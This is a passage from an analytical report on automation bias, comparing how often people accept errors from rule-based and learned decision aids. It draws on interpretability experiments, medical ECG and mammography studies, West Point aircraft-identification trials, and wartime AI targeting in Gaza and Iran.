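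To measure the effect of opacity alone, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave people the same predictions with and without the reasoning behind them. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a number and adds up the results. The numbers were learned from data on past sales, but anyone could read the model like a written rule. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

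Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too much for a one-bedroom home. Participants who saw the numbers could in principle have worked this out.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the numbers correct the large error less? |
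|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices and fees cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they knew about the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants read a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

On typical apartments, people followed the readable two-feature model about as closely as the opaque eight-feature one. They were better at guessing the readable model's predictions, so they understood it to some degree, but this didn't help them catch its large mistake. In three of the four experiments, people who saw only the mistaken prediction moved further away from it than people who could also see how the readable model worked.

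Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The warning supports this, because it only prompted people to look at the bedrooms and bathrooms and gave no information about the model. The warning resembles Shaya's proposal that software pass an image to an analyst when the radar angle is unfamiliar. Such a warning works equally well whether or not the user can read the model.

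A pilot for the third experiment suggests another way a readable model can do harm. Participants gave their own estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the simple model's numbers on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the prediction they had not yet seen, probably because they had begun to use the same numbers. This made their first estimates less independent of the model. A crew that has learned a classification rule thoroughly might likewise come to judge tracks as the rule does and make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, shared mistakes were the ones that people almost always let through.

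The participants were members of the public who were paid the same however accurate their estimates were. They were estimating prices, so the researchers measured how far their estimates differed from the machine's prediction, not how often they accepted a wrong label. A trained crew that knows which conditions to question might make better use of a rule. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that seeing how a machine works is enough to make people better at correcting it.

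The researchers knew the model would get the apartment with three bathrooms wrong because they had read its coefficients. An engineer can likewise read a classification rule and find faults in it before a crew uses it. That lowers e, the machine's error rate, whatever happens to f.

### Explanations that persuade

A deep network can't be reduced to a few numbers on a screen, so engineers often add software that explains each label separately. For text, it usually highlights the words that most influenced the label, and for images it can highlight regions. If opacity increases f, such explanations should reduce it.

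Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks. The tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

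The explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that supported the answer were right 88% of the time. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. This helped them when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

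Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, based on a test-preparation book, so people received a plausible case for the AI's answer even when it was wrong. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that the features that make explanations persuasive can also lead users to trust an untrustworthy system. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and an explanation may reinforce this.

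The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Most people working without help got most of these reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the AI's clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They offer this only as a possible reason, since the tasks differed in other ways. It fits the result from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Errors that look strange to people can be easier to catch, even when an explanation comes with them.

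People's stated trust may not reveal these effects. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), an online experiment with 380 people, explanations led participants to rely more on an AI's price recommendations for some decisions but did not change how much they said they trusted it. Reliance depended more on whether the decision was to raise or lower a price than on the explanations.

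### Explanations that people can check

Some explanations do reduce f. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this by asking participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its supposed route highlighted on the maze, and this route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

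In the first of their five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to f in small and medium mazes. People could solve the small ones with little effort. In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, the route reduced f. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, f was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. In later studies, explanations that were easier to follow and higher pay for correct answers each reduced f further.

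This fits the earlier point that a check is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. If a new machine makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, checking it is worth a tenth as much. If an explanation also cut the time and effort of checking to a tenth, a crew would have as much reason to check the new machine as the old one.

But the maze is an unusually favourable case. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer, but that most don't allow this. A route through a maze is easy to verify because a person can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review, or a list of the features that mattered most, show how the model reached its answer but leave the user to judge whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also built their explanations so that every wrong answer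 had a visible fault, which a real network's explanations may not have.

Targeting software could offer something closer to the highlighted route by marking the supposed launch tubes on a picture of a vehicle, so that an analyst could zoom in and see whether they are tubes or a ladder. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the network is harder to use. If it highlights the ground around the vehicle, an analyst who knows that networks can rely on the background has a reason to doubt the classification. An analyst who doesn't know this may just take the coloured patches as a sign that the software has examined the picture carefully.

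By the same standard, a written rule is often a poor explanation. If the Patriot display had listed the conditions behind the label, the crew would have read that the object was descending steeply towards them and returning no code, all of which was true of the Tornado. The list would have let the crew check that the software had applied its rule correctly, but not that the object was a missile.

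### What opacity takes away

None of these experiments shows that people accept more errors because a machine is opaque. In the apartment experiments, people corrected a large mistake about as well or better when the model was opaque. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation of the AI's answers caught more of its errors in two of three tasks. The mazes do show that people who don't see the reasoning can lose an easy way to check the answer.

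How much an operator gains from reading a rule's conditions depends on what else he can check. Suppose the conditions expose 20% of errors, a video independently exposes 60%, and the operator always acts on what he finds. Without the video, reading the conditions reduces the share of errors he misses from 100% to 80%. With the video, it reduces that share from 40% to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

| What the operator has | f when the display shows the conditions | f when it shows only the label |
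|---|---|---|
| Video | 32% | 40% |
| Only the radar symbol | 80% | 100% |

With these invented figures, opacity raises f by 8 percentage points for the operator with a video and by 20 for the operator without one. Opacity could also lower f. If reading the conditions distracts the operator with the video, so that the video exposes only 45% of errors, f is 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% with the conditions, compared with 40% without them.

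Written rules should therefore help most where the crew has no other evidence, provided that the display shows the rules' conditions and the crew has the training and time to question them. The Patriot display did not show these conditions to the crew that shot down the Tornado, so replacing its software with a neural network would not have removed any reasons the crew could see.

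## Has anyone compared people using rule-based and learned aids directly?

No published experiment, military or civilian, seems to have given one group a rule-based aid and another a learned aid for the same job, and then counted how many of the aid's errors each group accepted. The experiments described so far instead varied how often a machine was wrong, which mistakes it made, or how much of its reasoning people could see.

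Doctors share ARI's worry, and they haven't tested it this way either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* argues that confident errors about unfamiliar patients could worsen clinicians' complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that generative AI increases automation bias because its fluent language conveys too much confidence. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

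### An experiment that would settle it

Suppose researchers have recorded 10,000 radar tracks and know what each object was. They tune a rule-based classifier and a learned one until each misclassifies 2% of the tracks, and randomly assign trained operators to one aid or the other. Both groups see the same tracks on the same screens, have the same time to decide, and are told their aid's true error rate. A third group works without an aid, to show how often operators would make the same mistakes anyway.

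The hard part is choosing the errors on which to measure f, the rate of following wrong advice. A fair comparison needs tracks that both classifiers mislabel in the same way. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 tracks

There would probably be more shared errors, because a track that is hard for one classifier is often hard for the other. But people would probably find those tracks hard too, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people most often let such errors through. Using only shared errors would also leave out the strange mistakes that are supposed to make learned classifiers worse.

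The researchers would therefore have to measure f twice, once on the errors both aids make and once on all of each aid's errors. The first measurement would show whether operators defer more to a learned aid as such, for instance because of its opacity or reputation. The second would also include the effect of the kinds of mistakes each aid makes. If f were the same for both aids on the shared errors but higher for the learned aid on all errors, the learned aid's mistakes would be harder to catch, but operators would be no more deferential to it.

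Such an experiment would also be large. To distinguish an f of 50% from one of 60%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would have to respond to about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 errors

if all the responses were independent. They aren't, because some people are more trusting than others. If each operator meets ten errors and one person's responses have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the figure has to be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. That makes about 1,080 responses, or 108 operators per group. At an error rate of 2%, an operator would need 500 labels to meet ten errors, which is ten shifts at the 50 labels per shift used earlier. At 0.2% it would take 100 shifts. Researchers could save time by adding errors, but the operators would then be using a much less reliable machine than the one in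 the argument.

### Electrocardiogram software

Medicine offers a rough substitute for a direct comparison, because doctors worked with diagnostic software for decades before learned classifiers became common. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as waves. Traditional ECG programs mostly measure the timing and height of the waves, apply written criteria and print a diagnosis, which a doctor is supposed to check.

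In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors at a Czech hospital read 100 ECGs. Half of the doctors were training in cardiology and half in other specialties. They read each ECG once without help and once with a single diagnosis, supposedly from a computer. The researchers had deliberately made half of these diagnoses wrong. The cardiology trainees agreed with 31% of the wrong diagnoses and the others with 42%, though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups agreed with almost 90% of the correct ones.

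In the final round, the doctors chose from four proposed diagnoses, one of which was always correct, and did better than when they had no help. But real software can't guarantee that its list includes the right diagnosis, and the doctors had already seen the same ECGs twice. Novotny and colleagues also mention a smaller study in which wrong computer diagnoses significantly influenced 30 junior doctors reading 23 ECGs.

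Records from ordinary practice give a similar figure. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region for whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them, and doctors failed to correct 36 of those errors, so f was 36 / 89 = 40%. Twelve patients received blood thinners they didn't need. *Black Box Warning*, a review article on language models in medicine, cites another study of ECG software in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

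Counting how often operators accept a label may miss part of the harm. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, about a hundred junior doctors read one ECG and a short description of the patient. Some also saw a wrong computer reading. It didn't change how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Similarly, a missile crew might report that it can't identify a track but still be more willing to fire because the software called it hostile. Experiments should therefore record what operators do as well as which label they choose.

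### Mammograms, before and after deep learning

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) marked possible signs of cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for the reader to check. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a British trial of one such aid, the R2 ImageChecker. They wanted to know how readers respond when the aid misses a cancer, but the trial contained too few misses to show this. They therefore gave 20 of the trial's readers a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the aid had missed 20. In the trial it had missed about a third of cancers, and they disguised the higher miss rate by keeping other features of the new set close to those in the trial.

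The readers recalled 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues were surprised by how low this was, so they showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the aid. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the aid had missed. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided on the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

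The 52% allows a rough estimate of f for cancers the aid missed. The readers with the aid recalled on average 0.52 × 30 = 15.6 cancers. If they recalled all ten that the aid marked correctly, they found 5.6 of the 20 it missed, so f was 72%. If they recalled the same share of marked and missed cancers, f was 48%. The true value probably lies between these limits.

A newer trial, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, used a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 test cases without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the tool and 39% with it. So f is 61%, compared with a miss rate of 29% without the tool.

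Readers let through an estimated 48% to 72% of the older aid's misses and 61% of the newer one's. This is the closest comparison between the two generations, and it shows no sign that f has risen. *The message matters*, an article on how such aids word their advice, describes experiments with computer-aided detection in which people missed more cancers when the aid failed than when they had no aid.

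Chen's team found a different result for normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the tool and 39% with it, so wrong advice seems to have made them more accurate. Low scores on the AI's marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall on that image without the AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may also have recalled fewer patients in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI. That would explain part of both results, since recalling fewer patients means missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms.

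The team also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers using the tool fixated on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These changes seem too small to explain why readers found so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would be closer to the strong form of automation bias than the weak one.

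*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest figures. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, and a supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

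### Why the two generations are hard to compare

| Work | Where the advice came from | How often it was wrong | Errors that people let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novotny and colleagues | Researchers, posing as ECG software | 50% | 31% and 42% |
| Swedish primary care records | ECG software | 9% of the two diagnoses | 40% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Early detection aid | Missed 20 of 30 cancers | 48–72% of missed cancers (estimate) |
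| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | Commercial AI | Missed 14 of 40 cancers | 61% of missed cancers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers, posing as AI | 30% | At most 54–80%, depending on experience |

In the experiments in the first and last rows, researchers wrote the advice and told doctors that it came from a machine. Neither experiment involved a classifier, so the apparent rough doubling of automation bias between them can't be due to differences in how rule-based and learned software work.

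The last row also overstates f. Radiologists can choose a wrong grade other than the one the AI proposed, and they chose a wrong grade about a fifth of the time even when the AI was right. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, rather than the same mammograms with and without AI, so their main figures don't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made without AI.

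ImageChecker, the aid in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, was not clearly rule-based or learned. Its developers supplied the test cases from a collection they had used to train its algorithm, so even this early aid had learned some of its criteria from examples. It also marked places to look at and left the reader to judge them, whereas the later systems proposed a grade. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. A proposed grade is closer to a recommendation than a mark is, so part of any difference between the aids could come from the kind of output they give.

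Experience can make as large a difference as anything in the table. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Among scans where the AI reported a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. There were only three readers at each level, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a hospital could change f more by changing who reads the scans than by changing the software. But experience doesn't always help. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation hadn't reported.

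In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored automation well when they had no other task. Most doctors in the medical studies also had only one task, and those in Novotny and colleagues' experiment had no time limit, yet the doctors still accepted many errors. An analyst who only checks labels may therefore miss more errors than the flight simulation suggested.

### The same advice under different names

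Researchers can also hold the advice constant and change only what they tell people about its source. This tests trust based on a system's reputation, which Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish from trust that comes from using the system.

A group of psychologists used this method in three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 people in the final samples. Participants decided on loan applications, or estimated the amount of suspicious tissue in a simulated X-ray or of a dangerous mineral in a container. Some read that their advice came from an AI based on deep neural networks and learned parameters. Others read that it came from an established decision support system with predefined parameters and a fixed algorithm, or from an experienced colleague. The two software descriptions nearly match the distinction between learned and rule-based software, but the difference was only in the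 description. All participants were told that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. The adviser then gave advice on ten cases, and for half of the participants it made one obvious mistake on the seventh case.

Afterwards they rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | AI | Fixed algorithm | Experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 76 | 78 | 85 |
| X-rays | 66 | 70 | 83 |
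| Chemical containers | 67 | 67 | 79 |

The psychologists had expected people to start with higher hopes for the AI and lose more trust when it failed, but found virtually no difference between the AI and the fixed algorithm, with or without the mistake. In the loan task, the name also did not affect how closely people followed the advice. People trusted the colleague more than either machine, whereas in many earlier experiments they had trusted machines more. The psychologists point out that the human adviser in those experiments was not an expert.

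The published comparisons exclude the 77 people who matter most for f, those who copied the obvious mistake exactly. They were about 17% of the roughly 450 who received the wrong advice. The psychologists left them out because they couldn't tell whether these people overtrusted the adviser or weren't paying attention. The raw data are public, so someone may be able to count how many of the 77 had the AI and how many had the fixed algorithm. With about 150 people per adviser, a difference of less than eight or nine percentage points could easily be chance.

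*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared AI guidance with human guidance, but not with a rule-based aid. Three of the researchers work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In the study, 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half of the time. On average, they agreed with the guidance on 48.4 faces when told it came from AI and on 46.9 when told it came from people, but the difference was not significant.

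These averages allow an estimate of f. Across both groups, participants agreed with about 13 more of the 40 correct pieces of guidance than of the 40 wrong ones. If that gap was the same in both groups, those with AI guidance accepted (48.4 − 13) / 2 = 17.7 of the 40 wrong ones, or 44%, and those with human guidance accepted 42%. In an earlier study, people without guidance misjudged these faces about 28% of the time, so wrong guidance seems to have misled people to a similar degree whatever its supposed source.

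Pearson and colleagues found that, among people with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those with human guidance, trust in other people showed no such link to performance. The researchers suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. The evidence for this is limited because the two questionnaires measured different things, and a significant result in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

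The word "AI" therefore doesn't seem to increase deference by itself. But a few lines of text before an online task give a system only a weak reputation, and the three experiments with a fixed algorithm took place before ChatGPT changed what many people expect of AI. Reputation may also matter more in some jobs than in others. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early research by Skitka and colleagues in which people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted information they could easily find. When the information was harder to find, such beliefs mattered less than attention and effort. If so, a system's reputation would have more effect on a drone operator with a clear video beside the label than on a crew that has to call another unit to check.

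An army can give a system a far stronger reputation than these experiments could, as the US Army did with Patriot's rule-based software.

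## How do soldiers behave with AI targeting advice, in experiments and in war?

Two linked experiments have tested how readily people abandon their own identification of an aircraft when an AI contradicts it. Participants in the first were members of the general public, and those in the second were future US Army officers. Neither experiment included a rule-based aid. The evidence from war is more recent and much harder to interpret, because most of it comes from leaks and none of it gives the number of wrong recommendations that operators rejected.

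### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants learned to look at the wings and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, all partly hidden.

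After most of these ten, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether it was right. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

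Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this with an index from 0 to 1 that combined familiarity with AI, quiz answers and experience such as programming. They report that the rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% further up and fell to 16% at the top. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

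The rise has better support than the fall. In their model, a person with index x has log-odds of changing an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), that differ from those of a person at zero by

1.289x − 1.547x²

The model predicts the most reliance on the AI at a knowledge score of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so the model predicts that reliance rises with knowledge for most of them. In the raw averages, the peak comes earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%. So the participants who knew most about AI probably changed their answers about as often as those who knew least.

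These rates also count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. Horowitz and Kahn give one result that separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to almost 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore have more effect on when people defer than on how often.

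Many participants also had little skill at the task. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser described as well tested, so it would be odd to call that bias. Participants who did better in practice deferred less. With AI advice, those who got every practice image right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

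### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked only at AI advice on the easier images, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

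Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

Even these rates are lower than f, the share of the machine's errors that people accept, because they leave out mistakes that participants made before the AI gave the same wrong answer. We can roughly estimate f if participants' first answers were as accurate as their answers in the practice rounds.

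| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, as a share of cases where the first answer was right (estimate) | 11% | 35% |
| f, including mistakes already made (estimate) | 31% | 66% |

On this estimate, about 25 percentage points of the 35-point gap between the two groups existed before anyone saw the advice, because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found something similar with their human-like aid. People had made most of the aid's errors themselves before seeing its advice.

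Skill may also explain part of the difference in switching. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but a score on five images is a poor measure of skill, since a person who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. The researchers suggest that West Point's training, including its training with AI, made the cadets more careful. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that AI training helped, since neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, were mostly men and received a little course credit, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The cadets took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. The 3.9% figure is based on only 20 trials.

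### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They also conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more open to correct advice.

Their counts suggest a different explanation. Most of the 229 trials that the researchers class as rejections of correct advice were probably trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. About half of the 516 cadet trials, or 258, should have carried correct advice. A cadet can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong answer, so if all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers on those 258 trials were wrong at least 89% of the time, far worse than guessing.

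If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they received correct advice that contradicted their answer in only about 59 trials, and they accepted it in about 29. They received wrong advice that contradicted their answer in about 199 trials, and they accepted it in 20. In that case, they would have given up about half of their wrong answers but only a tenth of their right ones, which is good judgement rather than aversion to the advice. These figures are uncertain because the advice may have been correct in somewhat more or less than half of the trials.

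By the same calculation, members of the public abandoned 35% of their right answers but only 20% of their wrong ones, which is strange. A more likely explanation is that more than 52% of their first answers were right. If 65% were right, they would have abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate, and their f would be about 53% instead of 66%.

### Trust in a label

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference in either group. The overall switching rates in the article's summary tables are about twice as high as these figures, and the article doesn't explain why, so the differences between conditions are safer to rely on than the percentages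 themselves.

Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. It does show that the cadets paid attention to information about testing. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had no way to know that the assurance was empty. The US Army gave Patriot crews a similar assurance before 2003. Officers who take such assurances seriously will do better than the public when the assurances are accurate and worse when they are not.

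The experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Every participant answered before seeing the advice, so nobody could miss something because the system hadn't flagged it. This limit matters because the most detailed wartime allegation about soldiers' trust in AI concerns a missing warning.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. Keating summarises an investigation by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that early in the war soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that as many as 10% were wrong. If so, f was close to 100%, and every 1,000 approved names could include 100 people the system had wrongly identified.

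According to early reporting, the soldiers had only seconds for each person. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think this was probably incorrect. In their account, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under its rules of engagement.

The two accounts describe different failures. If soldiers approved names within seconds because they believed the machine, they overtrusted it. But commanders may have judged its reliability accurately if they knew roughly how often it was wrong and accepted that error rate. Their fault would then lie in how many wrongful deaths they were prepared to accept. A soldier who approved every name above the chosen level would be following a policy, so his approvals would be weak evidence of whether he trusted the software.

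The threshold that commanders set for naming someone as a target can matter more than how carefully soldiers check the names. In an invented example, a strict threshold produces 1,000 names, of which 50 (5%) are wrong, and a looser one adds 2,000 names, of which 400 (20%) are wrong.

- strict level: 1,000 × 5% = 50 wrong names
- looser level: 50 + 2,000 × 20% = 450 wrong names

If soldiers approve everything under the strict level but catch half of the errors under the looser one, f falls from 100% to 50%. But 225 wrong names still get through, more than four times as many as under the strict level, and many more people die.

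People don't always defer to AI advice when they have little time to review it. The cadets had at most 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, and they rarely changed a correct answer. But one picture contained everything they needed. Nobody can check in 10 seconds whether a person in a database belongs to an armed group, unless someone has already assembled the evidence.

### Maven in the war with Iran

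When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Project Maven began with image recognition, but the platform does far more. It combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence and presents them to planners and commanders (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) adds that it ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and helped generate and prioritise targets. Senior US officials said it also helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

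*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. US forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, by a White House count. The 86-second average does not show how long reviewing each target took, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war.

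The number of reviewers matters as much as the pace. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which before 2026 used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If an army cuts its staff by a factor of 100 but keeps the same number of targets, each remaining person has 100 times as many to consider. The software may do enough of the work to make up for this, but it can't independently check its own output.

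Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack. Both statements can be true, because a person can have final authority over a decision but almost no time to make it.

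### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* puts the toll at at least 175. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

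The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. Officials told Bloomberg in October that investigators had nearly finished several months earlier, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The public account therefore depends on officials who spoke anonymously.

The officials say the error began with people. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. It had since been walled off and given its own entrances, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report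 that investigators regarded the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

On this account, the wrong label came from an old database entry. The New Indian Express stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't show that a learned classifier labelled the building as military. A classifier that compared recent images with the database might even have exposed the mistake.

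Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports officials as saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If the officials are right, this was an omission error, in which staff didn't recheck the record because no warning appeared.

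Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It then built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If Maven had no such function in February, the staff trusted it for a check it had never performed. That is overtrust, but it is unrelated to how accurately a classifier labels images, and it could happen with any database that people assume someone else has checked. A simple written rule could have helped, such as one blocking any target whose record no analyst had confirmed in the past year.

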